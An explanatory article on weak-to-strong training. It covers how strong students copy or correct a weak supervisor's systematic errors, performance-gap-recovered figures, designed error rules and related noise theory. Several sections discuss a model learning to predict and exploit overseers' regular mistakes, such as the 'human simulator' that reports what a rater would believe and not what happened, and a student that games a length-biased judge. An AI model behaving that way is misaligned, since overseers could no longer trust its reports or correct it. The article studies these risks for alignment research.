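# Systematic and adversarially correlated supervisor errors in weak-to-strong training

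## What is a systematic supervisor error, and how does it differ from random label noise?

In weak-to-strong training, a capable model, called the strong student, learns a task from labels supplied by a weak supervisor, which is either a less capable model or a person. A label is the answer attached to a training example, such as "compliant" or "not compliant" for a chatbot's reply. Ordinarily, labels come from somebody who knows the task better than the model does.

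Researchers study the reversed arrangement because people may soon be in the supervisor's position. Developers steer their models largely by training them on human judgements, but *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) argued that people will be unable to reliably judge the work of models far more capable than themselves, such as a million lines of intricate code. The paper proposed an analogy that researchers can test now, in which a small language model stands in for the human judge and a large one for the superhuman model.

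Every weak supervisor makes mistakes, and their effect on the student depends heavily on which examples it mislabels, often more than on how many. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many examples, but mistakes that follow a coherent wrong rule do not, and the student may learn that rule instead of the intended task.

### Three training runs and one ratio

An experiment modeled on the work of Burns and colleagues takes three training runs. The experimenters first fine-tune a small pretrained model, which means training it further on one narrow task, with correct labels. This model becomes the weak supervisor, and its predictions on a fresh set of examples become the weak labels. Next they fine-tune a large pretrained model on the weak labels, mistakes included, to get the strong student. Last, they fine-tune another copy of the large pretrained model on correct labels. Its score is the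 strong ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do when its training labels have no errors. The experimenters score all three models against ground truth, which the student never sees.

The performance gap recovered, or PGR, puts the three scores into one number:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor is right on 80% of test examples, the ceiling is 96% and the student reaches 88%. The student has gained 8 of a possible 16 points, so its PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student matched its supervisor, 1 means it reached the ceiling, and a negative PGR means it did worse than its supervisor. In the original experiments, nearly all students had a PGR above 0, but the size of the gain varied widely by task.

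PGR is an average over the whole test set, so a student that corrects half of each kind of supervisor error can have the same PGR as one that corrects every random error and copies every systematic one.

### Kinds of wrong label

*Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) sorts the standard models of noise by what the wrong label depends on. Under symmetric noise, every example has the same chance of a wrong label, and every wrong answer is equally likely. Under label-dependent noise, the chance varies with the true answer, as when annotators mistake sevens for ones more often than they mistake threes for ones. Under instance-dependent noise, the chance of a wrong label varies with the example itself.

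Random label noise here means noise that is independent of the example's content. A systematic error is a wrong label that can be predicted from the example, because the supervisor is following a wrong rule, called the error rule. The inputs on which that rule gives the wrong answer are its error region. Systematic errors are an extreme form of instance-dependent noise, in which the chance of a wrong label depends on the input. An annotator who mislabels 5% of sharp photographs and 30% of blurred ones produces instance-dependent noise, but most of their labels on blurred photographs are still right. By contrast, an annotator who calls every blurred dog a wolf is following an error rule. Burns and colleagues classed weak models' mistakes as instance-dependent and expected them to be much harder to deal with than uniform noise.

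An error is adversarially correlated if it occurs where it does the most damage to what the student learns, or if it rewards an answer for pleasing or persuading the supervisor. A judge makes this kind of error when it approves any reply that claims confidently enough to have followed the instructions. These errors can arise without an adversary planning them, as long as they correlate with something a student could exploit.

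### One supervisor in two versions

Suppose a supervisor has to judge whether replies follow an instruction, and is wrong on 20% of them. In case A the wrong labels fall at random. In case B the supervisor judges short replies perfectly but marks every reply of more than 300 words as compliant, perhaps because length looks like effort. Take 1,000 replies, 600 of them short and 400 long, with half of each group following the instruction. On average the labels come out like this:

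| Kind of reply | Number | Case A: right / wrong labels | Case B: right / wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, follows the instruction | 300 | 240 / 60 | 300 / 0 |
| Short, does not follow it | 300 | 240 / 60 | 300 / 0 |
| Long, follows the instruction | 200 | 160 / 40 | 200 / 0 |
| Long, does not follow it | 200 | 160 / 40 | 0 / 200 |
| All replies | 1,000 | 800 / 200 | 800 / 200 |

Both supervisors are 80% accurate, but in case A right labels outnumber wrong ones four to one in every row. A student that learns the most common label for each kind of reply therefore learns the right one, and more data makes this more reliable. With only five examples of a kind, wrong labels outnumber right ones about 6% of the time; with 25 examples, this happens about 0.04% of the time. Training a neural network has an effect similar to a majority vote, because each example pushes the weights slightly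 and opposite pushes from similar inputs largely cancel.

In case B, the wrong labels in the bottom row don't cancel out. The long replies that ignore the instruction are the error region, and the student sees only wrong labels for them. Ten times as much data would supply 2,000 wrong labels for these replies and no right ones.

The same point takes two lines of algebra. Let p be the probability that a given reply is compliant, and q the probability that its label reads "compliant". If labels flip at random at a rate r, then q = (1 − r)p + r(1 − p), which rearranges to

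q − ½ = (1 − 2r)(p − ½).

When r is below ½, q and p lie on the same side of ½, so the more likely label is the correct one. At r = 0.2, q is 0.6 times as far from ½ as p is. Zhu and colleagues generalize this with a measure called relative signal strength, which for two classes is the ratio of q − ½ to p − ½, or zero if that ratio is negative. It is 0.6 everywhere in Case A, while in Case B it is 1 outside the error region and 0 inside it.

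From this measure they derive limits on how far a classifier that learns from noisy labels must fall short of the best possible one. Part of the shortfall shrinks as the training set grows, in proportion to 1/(κ√n), where n is the number of examples and κ the signal strength. The rest depends on the share of inputs where the signal is absent or too weak, and more noisy data does not reduce it. Case A has only the first part, and by this formula a student needs about 2.8 times as many noisy examples as clean ones to do equally well. In case B, a student that takes the labels at face value stays 20 points short however many examples it sees. Zhu and colleagues also prove that training as if the labels were clean is close to the best strategy in the worst case, so more sophisticated processing of the same labels does not solve the problem in general. *Binary Classification with Instance and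 Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) similarly concludes that a learner cannot succeed with noisy samples of this kind unless it also has some clean ones or makes strong assumptions about the data.

Deep networks can tolerate a lot of random label noise. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that certain deep networks trained with such noise still approach the best possible classifier, given enough data, as long as the share of wrong labels stays below (K − 1)/K for K classes. This limit is one half for two classes and 90% for ten. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment close to this limit, which added 100 randomly labelled images to a set of handwritten digits for every correctly labelled one. Only about 11 labels in 101 were then correct,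 compared with 10.1 expected by chance, but a network trained on the mixture still classified more than 90% of test digits correctly.

Rolnick and colleagues also tried noise that favoured particular wrong digits. Accuracy held up until the most common wrong digit was nearly as frequent as the right one, as the majority argument implies. However, their noise could depend on the true digit but never on the individual image, and they assumed that no adversary was choosing the errors. The experiments therefore bear on case A and similar cases, but not on case B.

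Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise*, did vary where the errors fell. They generated points in a plane belonging to as many as ten classes, corrupted a chosen share of the labels and trained a small network on the result. Under uniform noise, the network stayed accurate until the predicted tipping point. When all the mislabeled points in a class received the same wrong label, the tipping point dropped to 50%, regardless of the number of classes. The most harmful pattern concentrated the errors on points far from any class boundary, where the true answer is clearest, and gave each point its most likely wrong label. This noise cut accuracy significantly even when only 10% or 20% of labels were wrong, because the errors were dense enough where they fell to create a false boundary.

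A supervisor's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what its student will learn. With enough examples, a student can reach its ceiling, a PGR of 1, even if its supervisor errs at random on 40% of replies. But if a supervisor's length rule mislabels only 5% of replies, any student that fits the supervisor's labels exactly will get the same 5% wrong and have a PGR of 0.

### Where the worry comes from

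In Case B, the rule that includes the supervisor's error fits the labels better than the intended task does. A student that learns "the reply follows the instruction or is long" agrees with all 1,000 labels, while a student that learns the intended task, "the reply follows the instruction", disagrees with 200.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, made this argument in 2016, well before the weak-to-strong experiments. In *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, he imagined teaching a machine the concept of a strawberry. One person puts objects in front of a camera, and another presses a button on seeing a strawberry. Each label results from a causal chain that runs from the fruit through the second person's eyes and beliefs to the button press. A concept from later in that chain fits the labels better because it also accounts for the person's mistakes. If a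 plastic strawberry fools the person at the button, "whatever makes this person think of a strawberry" matches the label, but "strawberry" does not. Yudkowsky suggested testing the problem in a toy model with labellers who "sometimes make mistakes in a regular way", which describes case B fairly well.

Yudkowsky's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* makes the same point about human feedback. It argues that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the best predictor of their ratings also predicts when they go wrong. The argument depends largely on the errors being compactly describable. To reproduce 200 unrelated slips, a learner has to store 200 exceptions, whereas the length rule takes only one extra clause. The argument concerns a learner that predicts the ratings perfectly, and the essay does not measure how close a given training run comes to that.

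The usual name for this failure, the human simulator, comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. In its thought experiment, an AI system guards a diamond and can predict what the vault's camera will show. A second component, the reporter, learns from human answers to answer questions about what is really happening in the vault. That training could produce two different reporters. A direct translator puts what the system has worked out about the vault into human terms. A human simulator reports what a person watching the video would believe. The two agree whenever the person is right. If a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the direct translator reports the theft and the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

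Christiano and colleagues point out that a single human mistake in the training data favours the simulator over the direct translator, because the simulator reproduces the mistake and so incurs a lower loss (the penalty for departing from the labels). Even with flawless data, the two would only tie. The team nevertheless treated data errors as the more tractable half of the problem, reasoning that a training method that favoured the direct translator on perfect data would still favour it under some small rate of error. They had very small rates in mind. If 10,000 examples were enough to train an honest reporter, training could tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000. In Case B, the labels are wrong on one reply in five. But their method was to look for any conceivable case in which a strategy fails, and this does not show how often real training would fail.

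A student can reproduce case B's labels just by learning that length counts, without modeling the supervisor. The difference between learning such a rule and modeling the supervisor becomes important when the supervisor is human. In another 2021 essay, *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano noted that a model that already has to predict people for its main task can reuse that ability to predict their answers, including their mistakes. Large language models are trained on far more human writing than text about the blind spots of one particular small model. Burns and colleagues acknowledged that this could make their results look too good, since imitating the supervisor may be harder in their experiments than it will be when the supervisor is human.

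### The opposing hope

The case for optimism, as Burns and colleagues present it, is that a strong pretrained model already represents the tasks people care about, so the weak supervisor does not need to teach it anything new. A model that can write complicated code should also have some representation of whether the code does what the user asked. The labels then only have to indicate which of the student's existing concepts to use, and imprecise labels may be enough for that. Christiano reports in his essay that a large fraction of the machine-learning researchers who were optimistic about alignment had a similar expectation. They thought some strategy would get sufficiently capable models to report honestly, while pessimists feared the models would game the training signal.

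All of this is consistent with the majority argument. The limits proved by Zhu and colleagues, and by Im and Grigas, apply to a learner that has the noisy labels and no further assumptions, but pretraining gives a student very many further assumptions. In case B, 800 of the 1,000 labels agree with the intended task, and a student that already represents "follows the instruction" might learn to label by that representation, even though it doesn't explain the other 200 labels.

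However, a pretrained language model very probably represents length too, and length is one of the easiest properties of a text to learn. Each additional long, non-compliant reply labeled "compliant" also pushes the student away from the intended task, so enough training on the same labels will overcome any fixed initial advantage that task has. Burns and colleagues accepted that, with infinite data, a student that simply fits the weak labels should imitate its supervisor perfectly and finish with a PGR of 0. They hoped for a better result in real fine-tuning because it uses limited data and stops after a few passes.

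## Does a strong student copy the mistakes of an ordinary weak supervisor?

Strong students usually copy some of an ordinary weak supervisor's mistakes and correct others, even when nobody tries to prevent the copying. Ordinary weak supervisors are small models whose mistakes come from their limited ability rather than from an experimenter who planted them. Researchers still disagree about how much of a student's remaining error comes from copying and whether human supervisors would make the problem worse.

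Burns and colleagues took the first measurements with models from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. On 22 language tasks, each converted to a choice between two answers, the largest students often had a PGR above 0.5. On chess puzzles, PGR could exceed 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size, but it was near 0 with the smallest supervisors. Results were worst in reward modelling, the task of predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, where students usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

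EleutherAI also found a positive PGR on every dataset it tried, except four where all the models were already almost perfect. However, *Trust Functions* (2026) still describes the gap to the ceiling as persistent.

### Accuracy rises and then falls

If a student picks up the intended task first and the supervisor's errors later, its accuracy against ground truth should rise and then fall during training. Burns and colleagues often saw this when the student was much larger than its supervisor. When the two were closer in size, accuracy typically rose throughout training.

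The students began to get worse on new inputs well before they had gone through their training data once. Networks ordinarily overfit by memorizing examples they see many times. These students had not yet seen any example twice, so memorizing individual labels can't explain the decline. They must have learned something about the weak labels that carried over to new inputs, so at least some of the supervisor's mistakes followed a pattern.

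To estimate how much this hurt performance, Burns and colleagues compared each student at the end of training with its best point during training, as measured against ground truth. Stopping at the best point added about 5 percentage points of PGR on reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks. These figures may be slightly too high, because the best of many noisy test scores is partly luck.

Stopping training by ground truth isn't usable as a training method, because it requires answers that the supervisor can't provide. A developer with only weak labels could instead stop when the student best matches a held-out set of them. On the language tasks, students stopped this way had a PGR about 10 points lower than those stopped by ground truth. Weak labels are a poor guide to when copying starts to do harm, because a student that copies the supervisor's mistakes matches them better.

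The same rise and fall appears in a theoretical model. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) analysed a simple image network that learns from the labels of an even simpler one. When data was abundant, the student corrected wrong labels early in training, but further training could make it worse. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists early stopping, greater capacity and stronger regularization (constraints that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely) among the existing explanations for why students beat their supervisors.

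How much early stopping helps depends on how quickly the student learns the task relative to the errors. If larger students learn both faster, but the speedup is greater for the errors, the best stopping point comes earlier and the gains level off. EleutherAI also tried to limit the damage by relabeling the data with the trained student and then training a fresh copy on the new labels. Even if the copy reproduces those labels exactly, it should do no worse than the first student, but the labels still contain the mistakes the first student learned.

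### Agreement on the supervisor's mistakes

Student-supervisor agreement is a more direct measure of copying. Let *a* be the supervisor's accuracy, *x* the rate at which the student agrees with it when it is right, and *y* the rate at which the student agrees with it when it is wrong. Then

agreement = *ax* + (1 − *a*)*y*

and therefore

agreement − *a* = (1 − *a*)*y* − *a*(1 − *x*).

The first term on the right is the share of inputs on which both models give the same wrong answer. The second is the share on which the supervisor is right and the student is wrong. A perfect student would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor is right. If agreement is higher than the supervisor's accuracy, shared mistakes outnumber the mistakes the student makes alone.

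Burns and colleagues found that agreement between student and supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, on all three kinds of task and for students of every size. They concluded that the students were imitating some of their supervisors' errors.

However, Burns and colleagues were surprised to find that larger students agreed with the supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller ones did, even though they were trained to reproduce those mistakes, had more capacity to do so, and were not stopped early. They call this inverse scaling, because the larger model does worse at the task it is trained on. They suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of other, smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data. Researchers who train one network to reproduce another's predictions have reported similar difficulties.

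A simpler possibility is that a larger model is more capable, so it would get more of these inputs right whatever labels it learned from. A student can share its supervisor's mistakes because it copied them or because it would have made them anyway, and Burns and colleagues did not separate the two.

### A dispute over the evidence

Readers have drawn opposite conclusions from these results. *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* is a fictional dialogue on the forum LessWrong between an optimist, Simplicia, and a pessimist, Doomimir. Simplicia cites experiments on handwritten digits by Rolnick and colleagues, in which a network learned well from twenty noisy labels for every correct one, as long as the right label was slightly more common than any wrong one. She asks why biased human ratings should then cause anything worse than a small loss of performance.

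The commenters argued about how accuracy changed as the most common wrong digit became as frequent as the right one. Although the share of correct labels stayed at only about one in seven, accuracy held up until the two digits were almost equally common. By one commenter's reading, it then fell from nearly 90% to about 50%.

That commenter took the result as support for the argument in *AGI Ruin* that regular human errors are the dangerous ones. The network learned whichever label was most common, so if people usually give the wrong answer to some kind of question, a network will learn that answer. Another commenter objected that mislabelling a digit often, but less than half the time, is also a regular and easily described error. If such errors were so harmful, accuracy should have fallen steadily as they became more frequent, but it didn't.

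The first commenter replied that the flat part of the curve comes from how the experimenters scored the network. If a fifth of the images of "1" are labeled "7", the network will give "7" a probability of about 20% when it sees a "1". But only its top answer counts, and that remains "1" until the two labels are equally common. This explains the results for uneven noise well, but not why accuracy also falls as uniform noise increases, even though the right label remains the most common one. A shortage of data may be the reason. Rolnick and colleagues needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy when there were ten noisy labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty.

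We can't conclude from this experiment how students treat a weak supervisor. Its noise did not depend on the individual image, so among similar images the right label was always the most common one, or at worst tied with a wrong one. A weak supervisor typically gives each input one answer, and whether a wrong answer is the most common one depends on which inputs the student treats as similar. The commenter who saw the drop as support for the pessimists also thought the experiment was not very relevant either way.

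The argument then turned to Burns and colleagues' data. The same commenter made a rough estimate from the graphs for the language tasks:

| Supervisor's answer | Share of inputs | Student agrees | Student's errors, as a share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60% | 90% | 6% |
| Wrong | 40% | 70% | 28% |
| All inputs | 100% | 82% | 34% |

On this reading, the student is wrong on 34% of inputs, and 28 of those 34 percentage points come from copying the supervisor's mistakes. The commenter concluded that copying was already the main obstacle to better performance. The 70% agreement on mistakes is a middle value, since agreement varied greatly with the student's size.

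One reply cited the finding that larger students copied fewer mistakes. In these experiments at least, greater capability did not lead to more copying.

A more serious objection is that counting all 28 points as copying assumes that a student trained on ground truth would get every one of those inputs right. Some questions are hard for any model, and two models with similar training are likely to share some weaknesses. If the supervisor and the student are the same size, they will make nearly the same mistakes even when both learn from correct labels, so almost none of the overlap is due to copying. Estimating the effect of the weak labels requires knowing how a student trained on ground truth does on the same inputs, which the graph of agreement did not include.

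### The missing comparison

Goel, Strüber and colleagues later made that comparison in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). They paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion and trained each of the 12 pairs on 15 of the original language tasks. They also trained the students on ground truth, then sorted the test inputs by whether the supervisor and the student trained on ground truth had each been right.

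The most informative inputs are those that the supervisor got wrong and the ground-truth student got right. Students trained on weak labels answered 71.9% of these correctly on average. Each task has two possible answers, so they gave the supervisor's wrong answer on the other 28.1%, even though the same model could learn to answer these inputs correctly.

The average accuracies give a rough idea of how much this matters:

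| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on weak labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on ground truth | 86.3% |
| Either the supervisor or the ground-truth student is right | 89.2% |

These figures correspond to a PGR of about 0.46. The supervisor was wrong on 20.8% of inputs. The ground-truth student was also wrong on about half of these (10.8% of all inputs), so the weak-to-strong student would probably have missed them anyway. The supervisor's other mistakes make up about 10% of all inputs, and the student copied 28.1% of them. This copying accounts for about 3 points of the student's total error of 17.5 points.

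The objection in the forum exchange was therefore a good one. If the same one-half applied to the earlier estimate, about 20 of the 28 points would be mistakes the student was likely to make anyway, and about 8 would come from copying. Copying would still matter a great deal for the PGR, because the trained student in Goel and colleagues' experiments was only 3.8 points below its ceiling.

Both calculations are approximate. Two training runs on the same correct labels would disagree on some inputs, so part of the 28.1% may be ordinary variation rather than copying. But Goel and colleagues trained their students with a confidence loss, which rewards confident answers even when they contradict the weak label, and plain fine-tuning would probably have produced more copying. Their students were also only a few times larger than the supervisors, whereas Burns and colleagues saw the clearest overfitting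 when the size gap was much larger.

In the experiments, students also learned correct answers from their supervisors that they would otherwise have missed. On inputs where the supervisor was right and the student trained on ground truth was wrong, the students trained on weak labels were right 42.2% of the time. A student that combined its own knowledge with its supervisor's could therefore exceed the strong ceiling.

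Goel and colleagues then asked whether the overlap between two models' mistakes predicts the gain from training. Raw agreement is misleading here, because two accurate models agree often even if their mistakes are unrelated. Two models that are each right 90% of the time on two-way questions would agree on 82% of them by chance. Goel and colleagues' measure subtracts this expected agreement and divides by the most that could remain:

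similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models actually agreed on 91% of questions, their similarity would be 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. The full version also uses the probabilities each model gives to the possible answers.

Students gained more when the untrained student was less similar to its supervisor, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Much of this reflects the difference in accuracy between the two models. After controlling for that difference, the correlation was −0.35, which is still statistically significant but accounts for only about 12% of the remaining variation. The result doesn't establish that lower similarity causes larger gains, because Goel and colleagues had no way to make two models less similar without changing their abilities. It fits the idea that a student is less likely to copy a wrong label when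 it already leans towards the right answer.

Such dissimilar pairs could become harder to find. Goel and colleagues found that, among 130 language models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had developed them. If a student already makes the same mistake as its supervisor, the weak labels reinforce that mistake rather than introduce it.

### When training makes the student worse than before

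A positive PGR means that the student beat its supervisor, but training may not have improved the student, because a capable model may start out more accurate than the labels it learns from. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) warn in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that fine-tuning on erroneous human supervision can leave a model worse than before. Their evidence is an experiment by Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) in *Critique Fine-Tuning*.

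Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three models of 7 billion parameters on 50,000 questions, mostly mathematical, with unchecked answers. For comparison, they also trained on answers that GPT-4o had judged correct. The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | Unchecked answers | Checked answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 20.3 | 16.1 | 21.8 |
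| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4 | 20.2 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 35.1 | 40.4 |

All three models got worse with unchecked answers. Qwen2.5-7B lost almost half its score, while the specialist Qwen model lost less than 3 points. These losses occurred even though Wang and colleagues kept the version of each model that did best on a separate set of mathematics problems, a form of early stopping that uses correct answers.

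The experiment is weaker evidence about human supervisors than Canavan and colleagues' citation suggests. The questions and answers came from educational and quiz websites, and language models had extracted and rewritten the answers. One of those models had 72 billion parameters, so the experiment also didn't test a small supervisor teaching a larger student. The error rate is uncertain too, because Wang and colleagues put it above 50% but also report that GPT-4o judged about 56% of the answers in a set drawn from the same data to be correct.

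Training on checked answers also did harm. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 85.4 to 70.8 with checked answers and to 59.5 with unchecked ones, so some of the loss probably came from the style of the answers or the choice of questions. When Wang and colleagues instead trained the model to reproduce GPT-4o's critiques of the unchecked answers, its average rose to 48.6, so exposure to wrong answers was not harmful in itself. That improvement depended on a critic much stronger than the student.

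The experiment shows that a model's prior knowledge doesn't always protect it from bad labels. But Wang and colleagues did not measure whether the models repeated the mistakes in their training data, so it's unclear whether the models learned a coherent error rule or simply became worse at mathematics.

### Why a human supervisor may be easier to copy

The most encouraging finding is that larger students copy fewer mistakes. This may not hold for human supervisors, because language models already learn to predict what humans write. Burns and colleagues call this problem imitation saliency.

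Suppose that human raters share a widespread false belief, an example also raised in the forum thread. A model that has read both expert papers and popular writing may represent both the truth and the false belief. Making the model larger could help it recognize the truth, but it could also help it predict what the raters will approve. When the supervisor was a small model, scale mainly improved the student's ability to recognize the truth. With human supervisors, scale could improve both abilities, and the experiments so far don't show which would influence the student's answers more.

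Burns and colleagues name a second difference that could make their results too optimistic. Their students had probably seen questions similar to the test tasks, along with human answers, during pretraining, which may have made the right answers unusually easy to elicit. To check this, they used AlexNet, an older image classifier, to supervise a newer vision model that had learned from images without labels. The student still did much better than AlexNet. But AlexNet's mistakes resemble human mistakes no more than a small language model's do, so the test does not settle the concern about imitation. Burns and colleagues suggest a closer test, in which children of about eight or nine supervise the strongest available models.

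They also suspected that how much the student copies depends on how easy the errors are to imitate. They could not test this directly with data from ordinary weak supervisors, who make a mixture of mistakes that nobody chose, so they ran a first set of experiments with errors they designed.

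## What happens when the mistakes follow a rule chosen by the experimenter?

When experimenters design a supervisor's mistakes, the student tends to copy the ones it can easily predict and filter out the ones it can't, even if the labels are equally accurate in both cases. The most direct evidence comes from three experiments in an appendix to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Later results mostly agree, but very few studies have combined a chosen error rule with a weak supervisor and a stronger student.

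Burns and colleagues conjectured that, of two students equally good at the intended task, the one better at imitating the weak labels will generalize worse after plain fine-tuning. To test this, they built supervisors whose mistakes were easier or harder to imitate.

### Errors the student can reproduce exactly

The first experiment used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations without changing the model. Burns and colleagues ran science exam questions from the SciQ dataset through a medium-sized model from the GPT-4 family and recorded the activations for each question as a list of numbers. They then trained probes on only the first *k* numbers in each list, for different values of *k*. Probes with a small *k* acted as weak supervisors for probes with a larger *k*.

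A larger probe can always reproduce a smaller one exactly by giving zero weight to the extra features. The student can therefore simulate the supervisor's mistakes perfectly, because it has every feature needed to predict them.

The supervisors learned from 10,000 questions with correct answers and then labeled another 13,000 for the students. The students barely improved on their supervisors and agreed with them much more often than the supervisors were right, which suggests that the students copied their mistakes. Agreement was still below 100%, probably because the students had limited data and a little regularization.

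For comparison, Burns and colleagues randomly flipped correct answers to match each supervisor's error rate. Unlike the supervisors' errors, these could not be predicted from anything about the questions. Students trained on these labels became far more accurate than the labels.

In a third version, Burns and colleagues mixed the two kinds of error by randomly flipping some of the labels from a probe with 300 features. Students with access to all the features came close to the accuracy of the 300-feature probe, so they removed the random noise but not the probe's bias.

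With this mixture, a student can have a respectable PGR without overcoming any systematic error. Suppose the 300-feature probe is right on 80% of questions and the experimenters flip a fifth of its labels. Then 68% of the final labels are correct: 64% that the probe got right and were not flipped, plus 4% that the probe got wrong and a flip corrected. If the strong ceiling is 90%, a student that repeats all of the probe's own mistakes but none of the flips scores 80%, which gives a PGR of 12/22, or 0.55. A similar PGR with an ordinary weak supervisor could arise in the same way.

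The probe experiment is a harsh test of the optimistic view because a new probe, unlike a pretrained student, starts with no bias towards the intended task and has to learn which features matter from the labels alone. The supervisor's errors also follow no rule that a person could state, since the order of the activations has no particular meaning. The experiment shows that students copy errors they can simulate, but it doesn't show how a pretrained model would respond to errors that follow a simple rule, such as one based on length.

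### Six kinds of error at one error rate

Burns and colleagues next tried simple rules on more of their language tasks. For each dataset, they compared an ordinary weak model's labels with five artificial sets of labels. They made each artificial set by flipping just enough of the correct labels to match the weak model's error rate.

| Set of labels | Which labels are wrong | What a student could use to predict the errors |
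|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | Those that a small model gets wrong | The small model's limitations |
| Random | A random selection | Nothing |
| Longest prompt | Those on the longest examples, in characters | Length |
| Shortest prompt | Those on the shortest examples | Length |
| Ceiling model unsure | Those where the strong-ceiling model is least confident | How doubtful the answer is |
| Ceiling model confidently correct | Those where the strong-ceiling model is right and most confident | How clear the answer is |

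The PGR varied widely between these sets, although all had the same accuracy. The benefit of methods such as the confidence loss also depended heavily on the kind of error. Random noise allowed good generalization, but Burns and colleagues cautioned that finding such a favourable kind of error is trivial. We learn very little from random noise about supervision by humans, whose mistakes are structured.

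Students also began to overfit much sooner with the longest-prompt rule than with an ordinary weak supervisor. With random noise, they often kept improving throughout training, because they learned the correct signal in the labels without learning the errors. If a student learns a length rule almost as quickly as the task, early stopping helps little, because there may never be a time when the student has learned the task but not the rule.

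The longest-prompt rule is strange because it reverses the correct label on all the longest examples, and a supervisor would have to know the right answers to get every one wrong. To fit these labels, a student has to work out the correct answer and then reverse it whenever the example is long. The supervisor in case B instead approves every long reply, so a student can reproduce those labels without considering whether the replies follow the instruction. Case B's rule is closer to how a careless judge behaves, and it may be easier to learn.

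The set that flips the confidently correct answers comes closest to an adversarially correlated error, because it puts wrong labels on the examples whose correct answers are clearest. Oyen and colleagues found this placement especially harmful to small networks trained from scratch. A pretrained student might respond differently, because its existing knowledge most strongly favours the right answer on these examples. Burns and colleagues drew no separate conclusion about this set. Errors on examples where the ceiling model is unsure should do less damage, because the student would probably have missed many of them anyway.

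### The supervisor's answer in the prompt

In their third experiment, Burns and colleagues made imitation trivial. They added a sentence to every prompt that gave the weak supervisor's answer, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?", or the same with "incorrect". A student could then match every label by repeating one word from the prompt. These were the average PGRs across tasks:

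| Training method | Ordinary prompts | Supervisor's answer in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | about 0.2 | 0.002 |
| With the confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 |

With plain fine-tuning, the students did almost exactly as well as their supervisors on every task. The confidence loss still helped on several tasks, but its results varied widely, averaging 0.046 with an uncertainty of 0.108.

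The labels and the student's prior knowledge were the same in both columns. Only the ease of imitation changed, and this removed nearly all of the gain. A student may therefore be able to do the intended task and still not do it if copying is easier.

The added sentence also made every mistake simulatable, including any that followed no pattern. To inherit an error in this experiment, a student only needed some way to predict the label, and a coherent rule is one of several ways to do that.

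This is an extreme case, because real supervisors don't write their verdicts into the examples they judge. A student would ordinarily have to predict its supervisor's answers. A model that could predict human judges' answers well would fall somewhere between the two columns, but the experiment can't show where.

### A supervisor misled by the background

Researchers have seldom followed up on these experiments directly. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* called for testbeds in which the training signal makes systematic errors that a model can learn to exploit, and described this as the most challenging situation for supervising advanced models. The closest study to a follow-up is *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025). Liu, Dong and Lei controlled the data that could lead a supervisor to learn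 an error rule, but didn't write the rule themselves.

A spurious correlation is a link between the right answer and an irrelevant feature that holds in most but not all of the data. For example, cows usually appear in pastures and camels in deserts, so a classifier may learn to judge the background instead of the animal. It will then tend to misclassify animals in unusual places.

Liu and colleagues varied the size of this minority in two places. One was the data that trained the weak supervisor, and the other was the unlabeled data that the supervisor then labeled for the student. They first analysed a regression problem mathematically. In the simplest case, the two models encode the background in unrelated ways and the student has plenty of examples. Their errors are then proportional to

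supervisor: *p* + (*t* − *s*)²*m*

student: 1 + (*u* − *s*)²*m*

Here *s* is the minority's share of the supervisor's training data, *u* is its share of the student's training data, and *t* is its share of the test data. The number *m* grows with the difference between the two groups' backgrounds, and *p*, which is at least 2, grows with the complexity of the supervisor's representation of them.

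If *u* equals *s*, the student's second term disappears and the student always beats its supervisor. Otherwise it may not. Suppose the minority makes up 40% of the supervisor's data, 10% of the student's and 50% of the test. The supervisor's error is then *p* + 0.01*m* and the student's is 1 + 0.09*m*, so the student does worse whenever *m* is more than 12.5 times (*p* − 1), and more examples from the same mix won't help.

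A fitted regression is most reliable near the average of its training data. If the student's examples have a different average, the supervisor's labels are off in a consistent direction, and the student can't average this error away. However, the supervisor in this model would learn the intended task perfectly with enough data, so its errors come from having too little data rather than from a fixed wrong rule.

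Liu and colleagues then tested the idea on four image datasets. In one, Waterbirds, the background matches the type of bird in all but 5% of the original training images. They paired five pretrained vision models as supervisors and students, and trained only the final classification layer of each.

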